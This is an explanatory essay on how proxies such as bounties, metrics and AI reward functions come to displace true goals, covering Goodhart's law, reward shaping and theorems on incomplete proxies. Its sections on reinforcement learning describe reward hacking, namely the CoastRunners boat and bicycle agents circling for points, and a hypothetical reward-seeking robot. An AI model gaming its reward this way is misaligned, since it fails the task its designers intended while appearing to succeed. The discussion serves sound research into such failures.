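# Proxy indicators and true objectives: how intermediate measures come to stand in for a goal

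## Goals, proxies and how one comes to replace the other

A proxy is something measurable that a person, organization or machine assesses or pursues in place of a goal that is harder to measure or act on. Schools use test scores as a proxy for learning, and governments use GDP as a proxy for welfare. People choose a proxy because it usually rises and falls with the goal. Economists, psychologists, management scholars and AI researchers have all described how pursuing a proxy can make it stop tracking the goal.

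In 1902, health officials in French colonial Hanoi feared that plague would arrive from southern China, and brown rats had colonized the city's new sewers. The sewer workers refused to hunt them and went on strike, so in April the city offered residents a few cents for each rat killed. Officials asked only for the tails because they did not want thousands of carcasses at city hall, the historian Michael Vann explained in *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (Gilbert 2018). The daily count of kills rose from a few hundred to between 7,000 and 14,000, and on one day it passed 20,000. After about three months, officials learned of live rats without tails. Vann told Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt* that people were cutting off the tails and letting the rats go to breed, that villagers outside the city had set up rat farms, and that smugglers were bringing in rats from all over northern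 Vietnam.

The goal, or true objective, is what the planner, designer or institution wants, whether or not anyone can write it down or measure it. In Hanoi, officials wanted fewer rats and used the number of tails handed in as a proxy. Optimization pressure is how hard people or machines search, select or reward options according to the proxy. In Hanoi it came from the bounty on tails, which gave residents a reason to look for easy ways to produce them. Proxy failure occurs when pursuing the proxy further undermines the goal. Hanoi is probably an example, since the payments financed the breeding of rats, but the daily figures record rats reported killed, not rats alive, so we can't tell from them whether the city ended up with more rats. The figures do show that the tail count stopped tracking anything the officials cared about. Reducing the number of rats was itself only a means of keeping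 out plague, and the authorities eventually found quarantine and the burning of infected belongings more effective, though residents hated both.

If nobody had paid for rat tails, the number of tails would have been a fair sign of how many rats had died. A proxy that people only read, without rewarding or pursuing it, is an indicator, and a number that works well as an indicator can work badly as a target. The American psychologist Donald Campbell gave an example from Chicago, where people trusted the census more than the vote counts, even though vote counting had elaborate safeguards and the census had hardly any. He thought this was because votes brought jobs, money and power, while politicians had until recently made little use of the census. His more general claim, known as Campbell's law and dating from the 1970s, is that the more heavily decision-makers rely on a quantitative social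 indicator, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. Campbell took the evidence seriously but admitted that it was mostly anecdotal.

The British economist Charles Goodhart made a similar remark about money at a conference in Sydney in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes him as saying that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". Central banks had targeted the measures of the money supply that tracked incomes and inflation most steadily. The relationships then broke down, most severely for the chosen measures. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), an account reposted on a central banking blog, Goodhart describes the sentence as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation.

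Most people now know Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's words, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Both versions describe a measure becoming less informative. This can happen without any change in how well the goal is met. Proxy failure is therefore a stronger claim than Goodhart's, and it needs evidence about the goal as well as the measure.

*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1995), an updated reprint of a 1975 paper by the management scholar Steven Kerr, examines the problem from the perspective of those who give the rewards. In one of its examples, society hopes that university professors will teach well but rewards them almost entirely for research. In another, an insurer measured the accuracy of its claims staff by counting returned checks and letters of complaint. Customers who were overpaid often kept quiet while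 those who were underpaid complained, so new employees soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" Kerr attributes such mismatches partly to managers' fondness for simple, quantifiable standards and partly to the fact that some kinds of work are much easier to see than others. He also allows for hypocrisy, since sometimes the rewarder wanted the rewarded behavior all along and the announced goal was never the real one. Diagnosing proxy failure therefore requires first establishing what the goal was.

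### Three kinds of proxy

Proxies miss their goals in different ways. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth treats the goal as a function of many features of the world, such as happiness or beauty, and asks how a simpler function might stand in for it. He concentrates on the subset proxy, which leaves out part of what matters. For example, a university department that measures research success by counting publications leaves out the papers' originality and significance. Its members can raise the count by sending journals many variations on the same article.

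A proxy may include everything that matters but weigh it crudely. Suppose the goal is αx + βy, where α and β express how much two features x and y matter. A planner who does not know these weights might use x + y. If the true weights are 3 and 1, an option with x = 4 and y = 1 is worth 13, and an option with x = 1 and y = 5 is worth 8. The proxy scores are 5 and 6, so the planner picks the worse option. The planner will often choose correctly when the options have a similar mix of x and y.

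A correlated proxy measures something that doesn't matter in itself but usually accompanies something that does, such as the rat tails in Hanoi. Raising a subset proxy or a crudely weighted one achieves some of what the planner wanted, because it counts at least part of the goal. Raising a correlated proxy may achieve none of it. In Hanoi, a farm could have supplied tails indefinitely without removing a single rat from the sewers.

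*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), an experimental study of AI agents trained on faulty scores, uses a similar division and illustrates it with traffic. A city that wants short commutes, and gentle acceleration to reduce carbon emissions, might misjudge the relative importance of the two. It might also use a different measure of the same concept. Or it might monitor speeds only on highways because monitoring every road is too costly, and so push congestion onto local streets. The highway case resembles a subset proxy, but it omits places the city should measure rather than an aspect of what the city wants.

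### Where the substitution happens

A proxy can replace the goal in a single planner's reasoning, in dealings between a designer and an agent, or in the training of an AI system.

In a planner's own reasoning, the proxy is typically a means that has become an end. The planner first wants it for what it leads to (an instrumental goal) and later wants it for its own sake (a terminal goal). For example, a person may save money to retire early, begin to judge each year by the bank balance, and never retire. Accounting researchers use the term "surrogation" for a related habit in managers, who come to treat a measure as the thing it measures.

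*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) reduces the mistake to a model with three states, whose true rewards are 0, −1 and a large number M. The state worth −1 is an instrumental goal, useful only as a step toward the terminal goal, which is worth M. Suppose the planner chooses using a score that also gives some credit for being at the instrumental goal, say a twentieth of M.

- Staying at the instrumental goal earns an average score of M/20.
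- Trying to move on to the terminal goal earns a low average by comparison, given how the model's transitions work.
- The policy with the best score therefore stays put, and its true average reward is −1.

The error is confusing reward with value. Being near the terminal goal is valuable because of what can follow, and a planner who counts that value as an achievement loses the reason to take the last step. The model concerns a reward function for a learning system, but the same arithmetic applies to a person scoring their own progress. The numbers make the example severe, and the example doesn't show how often real proxies contain this error.

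When a designer sets a target for an agent to meet, the target can replace the goal even if the agent understands the goal. Hanoi's residents could see what the French wanted, but they had their own purposes and little reason to serve a colonial government. Designers sometimes contribute too. Goodhart noted that authorities who have set a target often want to show that they have met it, and may hold back when they notice manipulation so that they can claim success. Oliver Braganza, who developed a general theory of proxy failure with Yohan John and colleagues, extends the argument to machines in the University of Bonn's *What do peacock’s feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023). He considers an AI system's objective function, the formula that scores its options, a proxy by definition, because it often seems impossible to capture complex human goals in mathematics.

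Training an AI system can introduce a further substitution, in which the finished system pursues something other than the score its designers used to train it.

### Reinforcement learning and what it leaves open

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and feedback. The system has a policy, its way of choosing actions in each situation. For a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is the reply. In each round, the system acts and receives a number called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the system's internal connections to make highly rewarded behavior more likely and poorly rewarded behavior less likely. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this as positive feedback for desirable outputs and negative feedback for undesirable ones. After training ends, the system continues to choose actions using the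 policy, whether or not anyone still computes a reward.

The grader is whatever assigns the reward. For mathematics and computer code, it can be a set of automatic tests, an approach that Bengio and colleagues call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For matters of taste or judgment, it can be a person. People are too slow to rate every output in a long training run, so developers often collect a limited number of human judgments and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them and do the grading. Any such training covers a limited range of situations, and distribution shift is the difference between those situations and the ones the system encounters later. For example, a chatbot trained only on short questions undergoes a distribution shift when a user gives it a long contract.

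A reward can go wrong in the same ways as a bounty. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls a reward misspecified when it ranks outputs differently from the true objective, so that a worse answer can earn a higher reward than a better one. A misspecified reward may do little harm as long as the system rarely produces answers on which the two rankings disagree, and early in training high rewards tend to go with good answers. Reward hacking means earning a high reward while failing the task the reward was meant to measure. It begins when training shifts the system toward outputs that earn higher rewards but serve the true objective less well.

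*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) offers a simple formula for the flaw in a reward model:

r = αq + (1 − α)s

Here r is the reward, q is the output's true acceptability, and s is a spurious feature that the human judgments happened to favor, such as length or a confident tone. The weight α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the reward follows the goal. If α is 0.7, a plain answer with q = 0.9 and s = 0.1 gets a reward of 0.66, while a weaker but showier answer with q = 0.7 and s = 0.9 gets 0.76. Training then favors showiness, even though true quality has more than twice the weight of the spurious feature. The paper constructs a case in which training against such a reward lowers the rate of truly acceptable answers, although the reward had looked predictive before training.

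Repairing the reward would still not determine what the trained system pursues. Training strengthens whatever tendencies led to rewarded actions, and several different tendencies can lead to the same actions. For example, a warehouse robot might be rewarded for bringing parcels to a loading door that is always green during training. A robot that heads for the loading door, one that heads for green doors and one that does whatever it expects its grader to reward would all earn the same reward, so nobody could tell them apart by their scores. If someone then painted a closet door green and the loading door gray, the second robot would deliver parcels competently to the closet. AI researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays capable in new situations but pursues something other than the intended goal. The third robot is reward-seeking, and it may behave well for as long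 as honest delivery is the easiest way to get a delivery recorded.

Writers on proxies therefore disagree about two questions. The first is how pursuing a proxy affects the goal. Some think it helps, at least for planners who could not have pursued the goal directly. Others think it must eventually harm the goal, or that measuring changes what people want. The second is whether an AI system, after training, pursues the goal its designers intended, a correlate such as the green door, or the reward itself.

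## The view that limited planners need proxies and can use them safely

Defenders of proxies argue that planners need them because they cannot foresee how every option will turn out. A planner who could do so could choose by the final result alone. Real planners have to stop calculating long before that, so they judge unfinished situations by a proxy, something they can see now. Without one, they would have no reason to prefer any option to another.

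Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, accepts this much, although he is mainly concerned with the damage proxies do. He argues that decisions require ranking options on a single scale, and that institutions have limited time and money for building one. Some of the relevant facts also arrive too late. Journal editors, for example, must decide whether to accept a study before anyone can know whether it will replicate.

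### Scoring positions in chess

Chess is a good test of the argument because the goal, checkmate, is undisputed and the rules fix the consequences of every move. A computer could in principle find the best first move by following every line of play to the end and working backward, but the American mathematician Claude Shannon explained in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) why this is impossible in practice. A player typically has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a 40-move game gives about 10¹²⁰ possible lines of play. A machine that checked one line every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

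Some games don't need a proxy. In Nim, where two players take matches from piles, a short calculation from the pile sizes shows whether the player about to move can force a win. Shannon knew of no such calculation for chess and doubted that anyone would find one. He also tried playing against an opponent that had no standard and picked legal moves at random, and he could generally give checkmate in four or five moves.

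His solution was to score positions largely by material. A queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, and the score is White's total minus Black's. The formula also subtracts half a point for each weak pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each available move, again comparing the two sides. Suppose White has a rook, a bishop and five pawns against a rook, a knight and four pawns. White leads 13 to 12 on material. White loses 0.5 if one of its pawns is isolated, with no friendly pawn on the files beside it, and gains 0.5 if it has 30 legal moves to Black's 25. The position then scores +1.

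Shannon thought that such principles were only statistically valid and that each probably had a counterexample. But a rough score has an advantage over a perfect one for a player who makes mistakes. A perfect evaluation would have only three values, for a win, a draw and a loss. It would rate a winning position with an extra queen the same as a winning position with an extra pawn, though the first is much easier to win in practice.

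The program uses this score only after looking ahead. It tries each of its moves, assumes that the opponent will choose the most damaging reply, and picks the move that then leads to the highest score. If White has three moves, and Black's best replies lead to scores of +1, −7 and −6, White plays the first.

A sacrifice shows how much depends on the distance it looks ahead. Take this position, with White to move:

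- White has a king on g1, a queen on c4, a knight on h6, and pawns on f2, g2 and h2.
- Black has a king on h8, a queen on b2, a rook on e8, and pawns on a7, g7 and h7.

White has 15 points of material and Black has 17, so the score is −2. White can move the queen to g8, giving check beside the black king. The king can't capture the queen because the knight guards that square, so Black must take it with the rook. White now has 6 points against 17, a score of −11. Then the knight moves to f7 and gives checkmate, since Black's own rook and pawns fill every square the king could escape to.

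A program that counts material after one move by each side rejects the queen move because it leads to a score of −11, while a knight check on f7 keeps the score at −2. A program that looks one white move further finds that the queen move leads to checkmate. Shannon gave the king a value of 200 so that no collection of other pieces could outweigh it. If checkmate counts as losing the king, the line scores 200 − 11 = 189, so the program gives up its queen. Both programs use the same piece values, but the second reaches the real outcome before it has to rely on them.

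Shannon noted that a machine would readily sacrifice a queen in this way, but only if the resulting gain came within its computing limits. Even looking three moves ahead for each side means evaluating about a billion positions, which would take more than 16 minutes per move at one position per microsecond. He therefore suggested following checks, captures and other forcing moves further than the rest. In the example, Black has only one legal reply to the queen's check, so the extra search adds almost no computation.

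He also wanted the program to count material only in quiet positions, because material is a reasonable proxy before and after an exchange but a terrible one during it. When White captures a queen in an exchange, for example, White is 9 points ahead only until Black recaptures.

### Paying for progress without changing the goal

A learning system has a similar problem when its only reward comes at the end of a long task. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square on a small grid. When rewarded only for reaching the goal, the agents succeeded in 2.3% of their final training episodes. Most of the time they never completed the full sequence by chance, so they had no reward to learn from. When the researchers added hand-tuned bonuses for progress, success rose to 100%.

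Adding such intermediate rewards is known as reward shaping, and it risks making the agent want the bonuses more than the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which expresses how promising the state looks. When the agent moves from s to a new state s′, it receives its normal reward plus

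F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ, at most 1, sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with a reward now. With γ = 1, the bonus is the change in potential, so the agent gains reward when it moves to a more promising state and loses the same amount if it moves back.

Suppose Φ is 0 at the start of a course and 5 at a midpoint. Traveling to the midpoint earns 5 and returning to the start earns −5, so a loop earns 0. With a flat bonus of 5 for each visit to the midpoint, the agent would instead earn 5 on every loop. If finishing the course earned 100, an agent that could make more than twenty loops would do better by never finishing.

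The cancellation works on any route, because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + (Φ₃ − Φ₂) = Φ₃ − Φ₀

This still holds with discounting. If γ = 0.9, reaching the midpoint earns 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5. Going back earns 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5, which counts as −4.5 because it comes a step later, so it cancels the gain. Waiting at the midpoint earns −0.5 per step. An agent therefore can't collect credit by staying at an instrumental goal the way the planner in the three-state model did.

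*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that when an episode has a definite end, the potential must be zero in every state where it can end. Otherwise an agent could stop at the midpoint and keep the 5, while an agent that went on to a finish with potential 0 would lose it. With this condition, shaping subtracts the starting state's potential from every policy's total reward, so it doesn't change which policy has the highest total.

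In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a university lecture on the theorem, Klassen (2016) points out that a policy that falls slightly short of the best total with shaping falls short by exactly the same amount without it, so shaping also preserves nearly optimal policies. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any bonus that can't be written as a change in potential may lead to worse policies unless the designer knows more about the environment.

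The potential doesn't have to be accurate. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) propose using a language model's guesses about an agent's progress as the potential. They tested the mathematics on a three-state problem in which the best policy is always to move forward, using deliberately bad potentials 10 to 20 times the size of the real reward. The best policy's total fell from 0.9 to −5.05, but it was still the best.

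Wiewiora (2011) helps explain why even bad guesses do no permanent harm. Many learning algorithms estimate how much future reward each action will bring and revise those estimates with experience. Wiewiora proved that adding potential-based rewards leads to the same revisions as leaving the rewards alone and using the potentials as the initial estimates. The proxy thus acts as a first guess, which experience can correct. Chess programs use material in much the same way, relying on it until a deeper search finds something better.

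Ng and colleagues tested the method on a grid where an agent had to reach the opposite corner and each attempted step worked 80% of the time. They roughly estimated the number of steps left by dividing the remaining distance by 0.8, and set the potential to minus that number. They reported that potentials based on rough estimates like this can substantially reduce learning time.

### The bicycle and the boat

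The theorem came partly from failures that researchers had already run into. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding toward the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 meters in radius around the starting point, earning rewards whenever it got closer to the goal and moving away again without being penalized.

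Klassen illustrates the mistake with a row of places leading to a goal worth 100. Each step loses 1, and the designer adds 3 for each step toward the goal. A step forward and a step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1, so an agent with unlimited time can earn more by going back and forth than by reaching the goal. If the designer instead uses a potential that rises by 3 at each place toward the goal, a step forward still earns 2, but a step back loses 4. The round trip then loses 2, as it would without shaping.

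OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar loop in CoastRunners, a boat racing game. Players want to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way, yet it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

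DeepMind (2020) cites the boat as a case of shaping that wasn't potential-based. If OpenAI's account is accurate, that diagnosis is only partly right, because the game had no direct reward for progress around the course that the targets could supplement. If OpenAI had only turned the target points into changes in potential, circling and finishing would have earned the same total, and the agent would have had no reason to race without a separate reward for finishing.

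These cases don't show that every informal bonus is dangerous. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, notes that most successful robot learning has used simpler shaping rewards without the theorem's guarantee. In Wang and colleagues' key-and-door task, a language model wrote the reward code and revised it after short trial runs. An early version paid 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, succeeding about 5% of the time. Agents trained on the revised rewards succeeded 97.6% of the time, although these rewards had no guarantee either.

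Wang and colleagues regard such repeated bonuses as more dangerous than a bonus the agent can earn only once, such as one for picking up the key. A one-time bonus can still make a worse route look better, but it can't grow without limit. They also found that well-meant bonuses sometimes hinder the agent. In a task that required moving between four rooms, agents succeeded 27.2% of the time without shaping and 17.7% with hand-made bonuses.

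### Proxies in everyday planning

People also work toward distant aims through nearer ones. Someone might learn Portuguese to talk with a partner's parents. The next visit is months away, so each evening the learner counts the flashcards reviewed. This works well at first, because a beginner needs vocabulary most. Later, the learner may find that the quickest way to raise the count is to review easy words again, which doesn't improve their conversation.

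The flashcard count works like a flat bonus, because reviewing the same card adds to it every day. A monthly test of how many words the learner remembers is closer to a potential, because forgetting a word lowers the score and relearning it only restores what was lost. But the test leaves out listening, grammar and the confidence to speak. The learner could check those by phoning the parents now and then, and might decide to spend the next month on listening instead.

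Such checks also have a drawback. Difficult skills often take long effort before they become useful, and a person who reconsiders the whole plan every week may never stay with anything long enough. Shannon's advice about quiet positions also applies here. Someone who leaves a job for a year to train as a midwife will see their savings fall, and their bank balance during that year is a poor guide to whether the training will make them financially secure. It will be a better guide once they have been working again for a while.

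People have less protection than the agent in the shaping theorem, though. The agent receives its full true reward every time it reaches the goal, in addition to the bonuses. A person has to choose to check their progress toward the distant aim, and can put off checking when the proxy is going well.

### Where the guarantee stops

The shaping theorem concerns which policies are best, but a learner with limited time may not find them. Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between a dead end worth −1 and a way out worth 10, and a bad potential gives it starting estimates of 20 for the dead end and 0 for the way out. If it always picks the option with the higher estimate, and each visit to the dead end moves that estimate a tenth of the way toward the true value, it will visit the dead end 29 times before trying the way out. If both estimates started at 0, it would visit the dead end at most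 once. The best policy is the same in both cases, but the learner with the bad potential would not find it if training ended after 20 rounds.

Hounwanou and colleagues acknowledge that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount. They have not yet shown that a language model's guesses speed it up, because they ran their trial, on a key-and-door task, with the shaping switched off. Asking the model for a score at every step would have taken weeks. It is therefore safer to rely on the theorem for the end result of learning than for its speed.

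Engineers training language models often can't meet the theorem's conditions exactly. *TACO* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, rewards intermediate steps by how much they improve an estimate of the final result. The rewards have the form of a change in potential, but the estimate is approximate and the training algorithm rescales the rewards. The paper therefore uses the theorem to support the design, without claiming that it guarantees the trained model's behavior. In their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn more generally that each added reward gives the model something new to exploit. They consider a single reward at the end harder to exploit, though it gives the model much less to learn from.

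A more basic limitation is that the theorem preserves the best policy for the original reward, even if that reward is flawed. If the reward comes from a model that wrongly favors a confident tone, potential-based shaping will preserve that bias. The guarantee covers only the bonuses a designer adds. It doesn't correct the original reward or rule out subgoals that a system picks up in training.

Institutions often have no true reward to which they can add a proxy. If officials in Hanoi had paid residents a cent for every rat by which the population fell and charged them a cent for every rat by which it rose, rat farming would have earned nothing. Anyone who bred a hundred rats would have paid a dollar, then earned it back by killing them. But to run this scheme, the officials would have had to count the living rats in the sewers.

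Chess programs and agents trained with shaped rewards can use crude proxies safely because the true objective eventually corrects them, when the program's search reaches checkmate or the agent collects the reward at the goal. The argument for proxies is strongest where planners can count on such a correction. It is much weaker where only the proxy is ever scored. Some theorists have proved that in this situation, under certain assumptions, continued optimization drives whatever the proxy omits to its minimum.

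## The view that any incomplete proxy fails when pursued far enough

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that rewarding or selecting by an imperfect proxy always creates a pressure that pushes the proxy away from the goal. They argue that this happens in brains, companies and animal populations for the same underlying reason.

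The pressure arises when the score has consequences for whoever produces it and there are ways to raise it that don't serve the goal, such as Hanoi's rat farms. John and colleagues observe that methods that raise only the proxy often take less effort, so people looking for an easy way to a high score tend to find them. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a process that tries variants at random and keeps the highest scorers will sooner or later find these methods too.

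On this view, "proxy failure" means any resulting divergence between the proxy and the goal. Like "market failure", the term doesn't imply that something has stopped working altogether. A proxy can fail in this sense while there is still progress toward the goal. For example, a school that teaches to the test may still teach children more than it used to, although its scores exaggerate the improvement.

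### Brains, companies and animals

The brain chooses between actions using rough signals of value, including the chemical dopamine. A burst of dopamine after an unexpected reward strengthens the neural connections that led to it. Many addictive drugs interfere with this signal directly, so the connections behind drug-taking grow stronger regardless of how the drug affects the person's health. Repeated use also makes the brain less sensitive to dopamine, so the user needs larger doses and other activities lose their appeal.

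Ainslie (2024), in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, objects that good habits depend on the same reward process as bad ones, so we can't identify the failures from the process alone. He suggests checking whether the preference lasts. A smoker who wants a cigarette at ten and regrets it at eleven has a goal that outlasts the craving. Without such a test, an observer could only say that the person wants to smoke.

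The business cases are easier to judge because the employer's goal is clearer. Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer, paid its typists for each keystroke, and some apparently spent their lunch hours tapping the same key. Staff at the bank Wells Fargo, who had strong sales incentives, opened accounts without customers' knowledge. At another large bank, managers of some of the least profitable branches soon earned bonuses for customer satisfaction. John and colleagues also retell a story, which they call apocryphal, about a Soviet factory that made millions of flimsy nails when the state counted nails and one enormous nail when the state weighed them.

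In animals, the pressure works through survival and reproduction. Some marsupials give birth to more young than the mother has teats, and the newborns race for a place. In 1920 a biologist watched 18 newborn opossums compete for 13 teats. Speed is a plausible sign of health, but a newborn that puts most of its growth into its forearms can beat a healthier one that grows evenly. In early human pregnancy, the mother's body uses a hormone as a sign that the embryo is viable. Embryos evolved to make a mimic of the hormone, mothers evolved to require more of it, and embryos now produce enormous amounts of it.

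John and colleagues admit that the pressure doesn't guarantee failure. A company whose internal targets drift too far from profit may go bankrupt, and a mother who chooses weak offspring leaves fewer descendants, so competition limits how bad their proxies can get. Some signals are hard to fake because they depend physically on the quality they indicate. Others inflate without becoming useless, as when every student's grade rises but the best students still get the highest ones. John and colleagues also have no formal model that covers all their examples, and they acknowledge that the link they propose between a system's complexity and proxy failure still needs rigorous testing.

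In a reply to commentators, they separate "closed" failure, in which pursuing a proxy makes it a worse proxy, from "open" failure, in which the proxy was poor for other reasons. The remedy depends on the kind of failure. For example, wider use of hiring quotas might help if quotas do little against discrimination because few employers use them, but it might do harm if quotas provoke a backlash that increases discrimination.

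### Why every omitted feature ends at its minimum

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) mathematically models subset proxies, which leave out part of what matters. It represents the world as a list of numbers, one for each feature a person cares about. More of any feature is better, but every feature uses up resources, and a cost function limits which combinations are possible. Each feature also has a lower bound. The person gives a robot a proxy that rises with some of the features and leaves out the rest, and the robot changes the world to make the proxy as high as possible.

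The main example is a website that ranks content for its users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and their goal is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

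Suppose revenue and engagement both start at 3, and diversity and well-being both start at 6, for a total of 18. As the system raises revenue and engagement and lowers the other two, the total can climb to 20, when all four stand at 5, and then it falls. If no feature can go below zero, the system stops with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 and the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1. The proxy, which is the sum of revenue and engagement, rises throughout, from 6 to 14.1.

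Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the process settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its minimum there. The proof supposes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

- Suppose the robot has reached the highest possible proxy score, but some omitted feature is still above its lower bound.
- Lower that feature slightly. The proxy stays the same, because it doesn't count the feature.
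- The cost falls, because every feature uses resources, so there is now something left to spend.
- Spend it on a small increase in a feature that the proxy does count. If the increase is small enough, the cost stays within the limit.
- The proxy is now higher than before, so the earlier score wasn't the highest possible.

The argument doesn't depend on how the robot searches or on which features the designer left out. Neth points out that it also applies to correlated proxies, since it requires only the proxy to rise with the features it counts. If people care only about x and reward only y, the robot will move every available resource from x to y, however closely the two were correlated beforehand.

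Reducing a feature to its minimum isn't always a loss, though. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the final state "may not even be suboptimal". Suppose x + y can be at most 5, neither can go below zero, and the goal is to maximize x + 2y. A robot that pursues only y ends with x = 0 and y = 5. This gives the goal its highest possible value, 10, because a unit of y counts twice as much as the unit of x it replaces.

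### Happiness without beauty

Neth works through a case with two features, which could be happiness (x) and beauty (y). The goal is x + y, neither feature can go below zero, and resources limit them to

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Each further unit of a feature takes twice as many resources as the one before. Raising x from 2 to 3 takes 4, and raising it from 3 to 4 takes 8. The best state is therefore an even split, with x and y at about 3.32 each, which add up to 6.64.

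Now suppose beauty is hard to measure, so the planner pursues happiness alone. Starting from (3, 3), the planner has 4 units of resources to spare. One possible course is to spend those on happiness and then take more and more from beauty:

| Stage | x (the proxy) | y | Goal, x + y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare resources spent | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Beauty cut to 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
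| Beauty cut to 1 | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Beauty cut to 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first the proxy works well and brings the planner close to the best possible total, but the later trades are poor. Giving up the last unit of beauty adds only 0.08 units of happiness, yet the planner still makes the trade because the proxy goes up.

Pursuing the proxy can turn out better or worse than doing nothing, depending on the starting point. The final state is worth 4.25 in both cases, which is a loss from (3, 3), worth 6, and a small gain from (2, 2), worth 4. But from (2, 2), the planner could have reached 6 by raising x to 4 and stopping before changing beauty.

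### Conditions under which the final state is worse

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell asked when pursuing an incomplete proxy must harm the true goal. Their answer was a condition that Neth calls Compactness. Ignoring the lower bounds, it requires that for any level of the goal, the set of states that reach that level within the cost limit is closed and bounded. Roughly, a planner who keeps trading one feature for another must eventually drop below that level, however low it is.

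They proved that every incomplete proxy can do unlimited damage, given a low enough lower bound on an omitted feature, exactly when Compactness holds. The happiness example meets this condition. If the lower bound on beauty were −10 instead of 0, the planner would end at a total of about −5.7, and with a bound of −100, at about −95.7. Happiness can't rise above 4.33, so it can't make up for the loss. The condition fails when the goal is x + 2y, because each trade of x for y is then an improvement.

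Neth objects that Compactness shows only that a proxy would do harm if the lower bounds were low enough, and the actual bounds may be higher. For example, the planner who starts at (2, 2) ends up better off because beauty can't fall below zero.

He also finds it too strong, because it excludes any goal with a limit on how bad things can get. Suppose the planner converts every total to a score between 0 and 1 while keeping the states in the same order. Every state now scores at least 0, and the states within the cost limit include ones with ever lower features, so the set is unbounded and Compactness fails. Yet a planner following the proxy still moves from (3, 3) to the same worse corner.

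He therefore proposes two other conditions. One, Minimal Balance, holds if every state that is best for the goal has at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Optimizing the proxy drives all the omitted features to their minimums, so it can't end in a best state. The happiness example satisfies this condition because beauty, which the proxy omits, is above its minimum in the best state, at 3.32.

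Actual Balance holds if some omitted feature is now above its minimum and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Pursuing the proxy must then end in a loss compared with the present. The condition holds from (3, 3), because no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but it doesn't hold from (2, 2).

These conditions also require less precision about value than compactness does. A change of units, like the change from Celsius to Fahrenheit, doesn't affect whether compactness holds, but other changes of scale may. Someone who relies on compactness must therefore think that differences in value have definite relative sizes. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states, and Neth allows the ranking to leave some pairs uncompared. Two people could disagree about how much better (3, 3) is than (4.25, 0) and still agree that the proxy made things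 worse. Minimal Balance requires even less, only a view about which states are best.

Neth defends Actual Balance by arguing that the world is already somewhat well-rounded, and that things are often the way they are for a reason. This is less convincing for some starting points, such as a famine. A relief agency that counts only the calories it delivers may leave people much better off, even if the food is dull. Actual Balance also comes close to assuming the theorem's conclusion. It already includes the claim that losing the omitted feature would be worse than the present, and the theorem adds only that pursuing the proxy far enough will lead to that loss.

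### The cost of a proxy, and a dilemma for decision theory

The loss from using a proxy depends on which state the result is compared with. Neth defines ideal proxy loss as the value of the best possible state minus the value of the state the proxy leads to, which is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4, in the happiness example. Actual proxy loss uses the present state instead of the best possible one. It is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2), where the negative number means a gain. Both measures require definite differences in value, so they rest on stronger assumptions than the two balance conditions.

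Ideal proxy loss indicates how much value is worth giving up to pursue the goal itself instead of the proxy. If measuring beauty and maximizing the true total used up 2 units of value, a planner would end with 4.64, more than the proxy's 4.25. If it used up 3, the proxy would be the better choice. But a planner who starts at (3, 3) already has 6, and so should do neither unless pursuing the true total would use up less than 0.64.

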